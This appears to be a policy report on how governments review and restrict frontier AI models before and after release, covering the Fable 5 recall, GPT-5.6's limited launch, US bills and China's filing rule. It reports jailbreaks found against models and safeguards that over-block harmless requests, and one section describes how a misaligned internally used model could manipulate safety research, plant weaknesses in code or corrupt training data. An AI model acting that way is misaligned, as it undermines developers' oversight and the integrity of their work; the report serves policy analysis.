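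People close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only the demand to take the model down. Anthropic says the written order did not explain the security concern either, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all of them, including much weaker models, could match the most serious result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities but did not publish their evidence.

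Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about whether worse ones would follow. An official who learned that outsiders had got past the safeguards within two days might reasonably have feared that somebody would soon reach the abilities Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5. Anthropic answered that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would halt every new release in the industry.

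Some of the officials' concerns may have predated the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes suspicions that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

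If that report is right, part of the government's case existed before 9 June. Officials could have asked for a delay or a smaller release before Fable 5 had any public users, when Anthropic could have agreed much more easily.

### Export law as a recall power

The state transparency laws don't let an official withdraw a model, and California's was the only one in force. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

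- **Emerging technology:** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence:** Export regulations let it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly, because the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access,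 which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none.

The department's best reply may be that a foreign company could ask Fable 5 an enormous number of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese developers doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that ordinary software carries a similar risk, because skilled engineers can reconstruct its source code from the finished program. Export regulations still don't count giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

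Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to rule while customers were still without the model.

The Commerce Department did not publish its order. Axios was the first to report it, Anthropic announced it on the night it took effect, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Like readers of a late model card, anyone overseeing the department therefore got the information after the decision. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking what standard the department had applied and when it had first raised its concerns. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the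 problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. They requested answers by 26 June. By then the models had been offline for two weeks, so the questions were more likely to influence the next order than this one.

### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account of their view, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that more senior officials had found inadequate.

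Anthropic expects the new classifier to block more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop reports that the classifier will probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems. Users had already complained that the original safeguards blocked too much.

It is unclear whether the fix required a shutdown. Anthropic controls the classifiers on its own servers, so it could have added one while the model stayed online, perhaps after suspending some accounts or features. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The order made the problem urgent, and the company worked on it with officials for more than two weeks, but we don't know how quickly it would have acted without the order.

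Anthropic also made commitments about future models. When a new model is a significant advance in an area that matters to national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. Some of this continues existing practice, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. The published commitment does not include the number of days testers will get.

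Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Gain in ability | It lets attackers do much more than they could with existing tools |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | An attacker needs little skill or effort to use it |
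| Ease of discovery | People can easily find out about it |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Officials might have scored it differently, but a shared scale would at least have shown where they and Anthropic disagreed. On 12 June there was no agreed level of risk at which a developer should fix, restrict or withdraw a model.

When the government relaxed the controls, it reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes this from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June.

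### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

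OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them. The company had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected officials to approve each customer. It therefore had some warning of a delay from a month of talks, but did not know what the terms would be.

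A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. The administration reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on two web browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a working attack.

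The government cited no law requiring OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The arrangement resembled congressional holds on arms sales, which also have no legal force. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, since the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier.

OpenAI complied with the process because it thought this was the fastest way to a wide release. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that this kind of government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad.

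Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. The White House rejected that description. After Axios reported on 7 July that OpenAI had permission for general release, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The statement is legally important because it means OpenAI could have gone ahead, but it does not explain why OpenAI would let officials vet its first customers if it felt free to refuse.

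### What officials could shape

Officials influenced who could use GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 9 July. They also gained time for more tests, which CAISI ran while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

It is harder to find a change to the model that came from those concerns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the general release, describes several improvements to the safeguards and where they came from:

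| Who tested the safeguards | What they found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using automated attacks | Its best jailbreak for many kinds of request succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks | Added safeguards that cut the rate to zero |
| Four private organisations, from 3 June | Various weaknesses | Addressed all of them before launch |
| UK AISI, over several rounds | Jailbreaks for many kinds of hacking task in every round, often within hours | Worked to reproduce and block each one |

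OpenAI credits none of these changes to US officials. The officials may still have prompted some of them, since OpenAI omitted details that could help attackers from the public document, and agencies may have given their findings in confidence. The public record supports only the conclusion that US officials changed when the model was released and which customers got it first.

The British testers at UK AISI had more visible influence, although they could not block the release. OpenAI showed them how its safeguards reached decisions, which a real attacker could not see, and changed the system in response to their findings. UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, but with GPT-5.6 it had both time and expertise. It still expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

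OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards, which block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than earlier ones, got in the way of legitimate work. The limited launch let it check this with a few customers before millions of people used the model.

### Comparing the costs

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access when the government acted | The general public | Testers, but not the public |
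| Warning to the developer | Hours | About a month of talks, but little warning of the exact terms |
| Government's reason | A reported jailbreak, which the order did not describe | Strong hacking abilities and the need for more testing |
| Legal basis | Disputed use of export law | None; the government made a request |
| Effect on users | Everyone lost access for 19 days | Most customers waited 13 days longer |
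| Documented change to safeguards | A new classifier | None attributed to US officials |

The two interruptions differed by only six days, but the Fable 5 order disrupted users far more. Suppose a security company starts using Fable 5 on 10 June to check its clients' software. On the night of 12 June, it has to stop or rebuild its system around another model. A similar company waiting for GPT-5.6 has to wait longer for an improvement, but it can keep working with GPT-5.5.

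The Fable 5 order also affected allied governments and companies abroad that had no part in the dispute. They were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The 26 June approvals went to US institutions, so many foreign users had to wait longer.

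Some of the harm to Anthropic continued after access returned. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in October the company warned prospective investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. A business choosing between models now has to consider that the government might switch one off overnight. This risk could make developers more careful before a launch, but it could also push customers towards open-weight models, which no government can recall.

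Delaying a release also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. Security teams that could have used GPT-5.6 to repair flaws in late June had to wait until July, and nobody can count the flaws they would have found. The harm would grow quickly if reviews took months or if officials held back every new model.

### Whether the Anthropic order was political

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulations that favoured it. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for controlling autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon had never applied that label to an American company.

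Anthropic sued over those measures and won. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence for them "slim", and WNYC's report is titled *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling concerned the Pentagon dispute, not the export controls, but it is a reason to look closely at the government's later claim that Anthropic's models threatened national security.

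Critics can also point to the treatment of OpenAI. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked across many kinds of hacking task. UK AISI found such jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, and the administration did not stop its general release. However, there are non-political reasons for the different treatment. Mythos 5 appears to be slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.6, so a failure of Fable 5's safeguards could do more harm. OpenAI had also worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, while officials believed that Anthropic was dismissing the ones reported in Fable 5.

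Other facts count against a purely political motive. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from damaging it. The administration lifted the controls after 18 days, and it also restricted OpenAI, with which it had a better relationship than with Anthropic. Political hostility may still have affected how patient officials were on 12 June, or how readily they believed the worst.

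The government could have settled much of this by giving its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued in June that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. The department could have withheld technical details that would help attackers. If it had published a standard, outsiders could have checked two weeks later whether GPT-5.6 met it.

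### Why early access was not enough

Officials had access to Fable 5 before its release, but they still ordered its withdrawal three days after the release. The burden on users is a reason for governments to intervene before a release instead of after it, but in this case early access did not prevent a later withdrawal.

One explanation is that the decisive information did not exist before the launch. No one had stopped the launch after thousands of hours of testing, and then Amazon's researchers found a new jailbreak within two days. More testers with different methods will usually find more problems, so a longer review by the same people might have missed the jailbreak too. A short limited release could have worked better. If Anthropic had given Fable 5 to Amazon and a few other companies for a week before launch, they might have reported the jailbreak when only a handful of customers would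 have lost access.

The officials who decided to stop the model were also different from those who tested it. CAISI has technical staff and regular contact with developers, but Bessent and Lutnick acted after a call from a company executive. On 24 June, Lutnick insisted that all the relevant agencies should have tested GPT-5.6, which suggests he wanted to avoid repeating this. Early access helps less when testers and decision-makers don't share what they know, or when they disagree about which risks are acceptable.

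The government also raised no objections before launch, but that silence did not commit it to anything. Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing on 2 June, but agencies had not yet built the process. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic they would treat Fable 5 as the first test of the new order. Anthropic could reasonably have taken the silence to mean it could go ahead, while officials may have thought they were still free to respond to later events.

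GPT-5.6's smoother release does not prove that holding a model back works better. OpenAI had a different model, closer relations with the White House and two weeks to study what had happened to Anthropic. Officials had just faced a lawsuit and complaints from allies, which may have made them prefer a quiet request. Any of these differences could explain the outcome. Releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June might also have caused no trouble, in which case the 13-day wait prevented nothing.

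Some weaknesses will appear only when many people use a model, so a government that reviews models before release may still need a way to restrict them afterwards. It could use that power more narrowly than the Commerce Department did, for example by requiring a developer to block one kind of request or suspend one group of users while preparing a fix. The developer of an open-weight model would have to find such weaknesses during a limited release, before publishing the weights.

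## Government review before release: the US framework, the bills and China's filing rule

When US officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, they had no settled procedure for reviewing a model. On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, President Trump had ordered agencies to create one. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), gave them 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. China already had a compulsory review for chatbots and similar services, but its reviewers look mainly for forbidden content.

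### What the executive order offers

The order describes a review in four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
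4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 March, shares it with partners on 31 March and releases it to everyone on 21 April, officials have 51 days with it before the public release. But the order sets only a maximum of 30 days, with no minimum. It also requires no gap between the partners' access and the public release, so a developer could offer officials three days and launch the following week.

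A draft from May, which the White House shelved and then revived, would have allowed a longer period of access. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Both the draft and the signed order rule out such an approval requirement. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for releasing one.

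That clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. It did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law ten days later. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. After Anthropic lost two models overnight, its competitors had more reason to take that advice.

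The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not meet it, even if the model could help someone make a weapon. This fits the order's main concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

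Officials finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, and it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a public list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, so officials could publish how many days they normally get, how many models they have reviewed and what happens if they find a serious problem on the thirtieth day. Without that information, Congress and the public can't tell whether officials treat competing developers alike, which was already in dispute after June.

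### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI tests models under separate voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of the newer agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and NIST did not give separate totals. The figure therefore shows that CAISI has experience, but not how often it had results in time to affect a launch.

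Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what an attacker could do after a jailbreak without having to find one first. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where specialists can use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that they could not share with a company.

The agreements give CAISI no announced power to block a release. NIST said they were meant to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", but it did not name any improvement that followed. UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 is better evidence that testers without a veto can change a model's safeguards, because OpenAI described what the testers found and how it responded.

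Staff from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through a joint task force. This arrangement was in place a month before Fable 5's release but did not prevent the confusion that followed, although in principle it should keep senior officials from being surprised by a model that government testers have already examined. The executive order may add to the problem by making the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models to cover, while CAISI remains the industry's main point of contact.

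### The 12 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out

All five developers with agreements offer their leading models mainly as hosted services. In May, neither Meta, which published Llama 4's weights, nor any Chinese developer had an agreement. But a late review does the least good for an open-weight release, because no one can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. During those 12 days outsiders could use the model, and Moonshot could still change it, delay the weights or decide not to publish them.

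The model's hacking ability was a good reason to look closely at it. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Twelve days would have been enough for some reviews. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, and a team that took as long with Kimi would have had four days left to seek a change before release. A 21-day review would have ended nine days after the weights came out, and the full 30 days in the US framework would have ended 18 days after.

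Limited access would also have been a problem. People using the hosted version could test only the model Moonshot chose to show them, with its filters in place. To learn what someone could do with a downloaded copy, they would have needed the weights or a version without safeguards. CAISI often gets such access from American developers.

It is also unclear which overseer could have required a delay. The US framework is voluntary and reportedly excludes such models. The European Commission can restrict a model offered in the EU, but it would have had only 12 days to gather evidence and act. So although there was an opportunity for review, there is no evidence that a review would have changed the release.

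Other developers could deliberately follow the same sequence, hosting a model first and publishing its weights after a fixed waiting period. Most users would then have the model while reviewers worked. The delay would mainly affect researchers and businesses that need their own copy. Some of those researchers want the weights to audit the model, so the delay would be a problem for them, but a developer could reduce it by giving them early access.

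### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress want compulsory rules. The most detailed proposal, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model, as in California, so it would not give anyone a fixed time to review the model. Publishing the weights of a model that is already available can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. If the Act had applied to Moonshot, the company would have had to publish a report by 23 October and probably a second by 4 November. Overseers could have used the first report during the 12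 days between those dates, but the second could have come out at the same time as the weights.

Outside verifiers might provide earlier warning. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety practices continuously. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of concluding that a model's new abilities had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

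A verifier with good access could therefore alert the government before a launch, but the system would take time to set up. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days, compulsory assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028.

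The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure answers several complaints about the Fable 5 order:

| Question | Fable 5 order, June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Disputed use of export law | Express power, and the only one the government may use on this ground |
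| Warning to the developer | Hours | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
| Reasons | None given in the written order | A description of the risk and the conditions for lifting the order |
| Notice to Congress | Members wrote to ask for an explanation | A copy within three days |
| Duration | 18 days | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |

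A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. It could ask the department for a hearing, where officials would have to show that their evidence supported the order. But a provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the Fable 5 controls did, could end before any judge had considered that evidence. The department would have to publish final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might never see the text of a provisional order.

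An emergency order could stop a release if officials learned of the danger in time. But it would bind only the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, so it would not cover most people who had already downloaded open weights.

### Other bills and the White House task force

The American AI Security Act comes closer to a compulsory review. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that it could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The bill's scope is broader than the executive order's threshold, but requiring developers to provide access is weaker than requiring them to wait for the test results.

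An older Senate bill, which Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. No one could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying with the programme, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent one.

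Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a third approach. Their draft would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September they had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the tests. The Commerce Secretary might also get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

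| Proposal | What happens before release | Power to stop a model | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer publishes a report by release day | Commerce Department, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to House committees, July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA gets access | None reported | Introduced in the House, September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developer complies with a federal testing programme | No deployment without compliance | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
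| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Undecided | Government could block certain models | Talks stalled, September 2026 |

During these talks, a coalition of advocacy groups argued in a letter to senators that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. The coalition asked for mandatory, independent evaluations before deployment (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

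Some House members prefer to let the government intervene later. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would require developers to build in a way to do this, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The White House has set up its own task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

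The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Emil Michael, one of its leaders, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Such a system could have given officials a fuller account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, but it would mostly cover problems developers had already found.

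### China's filing rule

China has more experience than the United States in making companies wait before releasing AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general-purpose chatbots.

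The developer first tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The application also includes test questions and a list of keywords that the service blocks. Provincial officials check the documents and test the service, then send the case to the national regulator, which may test the service again. Although the Chinese term means "filing", the developer normally waits for the regulator to accept the filing before opening the service to the public.

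China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard with similar tests followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. It also gives pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
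| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The document also lists models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons as dangers developers should pay attention to, but it sets no pass mark for them.

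By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them that year. Local offices had registered another 105 applications that used an already filed model, through a simpler process. These figures show that a government can run a compulsory review for a large industry without stopping launches altogether. But they count services, many of them specialised, so they are not evidence that China could examine 238 frontier models a year.

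The wait can be long and hard to predict. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a Hangzhou company failed its first review without a clear explanation. It asked other companies what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August. The filing rule explains only part of that delay, because it took effect just over two weeks before the public release.

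China's review changes products. According to the Financial Times, developers removed problematic material from their training data and built filters for sensitive words and topics, and chatbots declined to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Companies had reason to make these changes because they could not launch without passing the review. CAISI cannot block a launch, and the public record contains no equally clear evidence that its reviews have changed products.

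But the changes serve the reviewers' aims, which are largely political. A chatbot could pass most of the content tests and still be very good at finding software flaws. The rule also covers services offered to the Chinese public and does not clearly apply to releasing open weights for developers to download. China's experience is therefore good evidence that the power to withhold permission influences developers, but weak evidence that it makes models less dangerous.

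### What testers can find in 30 days

Thirty days is long enough to discover many problems. UK AISI often needed only hours to find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 after about three weeks. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each attempt, and testers make *n* independent attempts, their chance of seeing it at least once is:

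*chance of finding the failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Suppose testers can make 10,000 attempts in 30 days and the public uses the model 10 million times in its first week (the numbers are invented).

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of finding it in 30 days | Chance in 60 days | Expected cases in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 86% | 1,000 |
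| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 10 |

Doubling the waiting period helps most with the failure in the middle row. It does almost nothing for the rarest failure, which the public would still encounter about ten times in a week. Real testers do better than this because they look for weak points instead of trying things at random, but attackers do too. For rare failures, perhaps including the Fable 5 jailbreak, a limited release to more people would probably help more than another month with the same testers.

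Some questions also take longer to answer. Learning whether a model helps beginners carry out laboratory work can easily take more than 30 days, because researchers have to recruit volunteers, train them and watch them work. Testers can start earlier on an unfinished version, but then they have to check whether the results still apply to the final one.

Simultaneous reviews also have to share staff. Four leading developers released models within about a week in September 2026. If an office could examine two models at a time and needed 30 days for each, the last two developers would wait 60 days for their reviews to finish. That would delay useful products, including tools for repairing software, and give officials a reason to hurry.

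OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June 2026, would set a deadline for government review to avoid long delays. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

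Khan also worries about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its testing methods with the developers it tests, because they have the models, the talent and much of the knowledge. Those developers could steer CAISI towards tests they expect to pass. Khan argues that the government could instead acquire the expertise to test models itself, and that changes to binding rules should go through public notice and comment. With only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

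Regulatory capture and secrecy are more serious when officials can block a release. A biased or hidden test wastes a chance to improve a model if CAISI can only give advice, but officials with blocking power could use the same test to protect a favoured company or punish a critic. A law that gives them this power therefore needs published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a quick appeal, even if the test questions stay secret.

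Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the deadline passes before the review is finished. Letting the developer launch may be reasonable for a hosted model, since officials can finish testing and still ask for changes. But releasing open weights can't be undone, so there is a stronger case for keeping those models hosted until the review ends.

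## Models in use inside the company before outsiders are told

A developer can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it. The US state laws don't require a public report until the release, and they require none if the developer never releases the model. The EU's notice during training contains almost nothing about safety.

Suppose a Californian developer gives its staff a new model on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 July. Its transparency report is due on release, 150 days after internal use began. By then the model may have written much of the company's code and generated training data for its successor, and cutting off staff access would not undo that work.

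The delay between internal use and disclosure matters most if the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the data used to train later models. Even if a report published on release day described these risks accurately, the damage could already have been done.

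Internal use is already extensive. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite the company's account of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used widely late in its development. Staff reported that it made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. A day may be enough to run prepared tests, but no outside body could review the model and seek a change in that time.

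Developers seldom publish the date internal use began, so most gaps between internal use and disclosure are hard to measure. The best-documented gap is for the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. Counting from that date, Anthropic published its risk assessment of them after 30 days, and METR published an outside review after 113 days. Both gaps could be longer, because staff may have been using some of the models before 15 July.

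### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services an earlier view by requiring large developers to send it summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

If the developer in the example sent its last summary on 31 January, the next would be due on 30 April, 88 days after staff got the model. If the developer had chosen a six-month schedule, it would be due on 31 July, 30 days after the public release. The word "reasonable" presumably rules out very long intervals, but the developer is the first to choose the interval.

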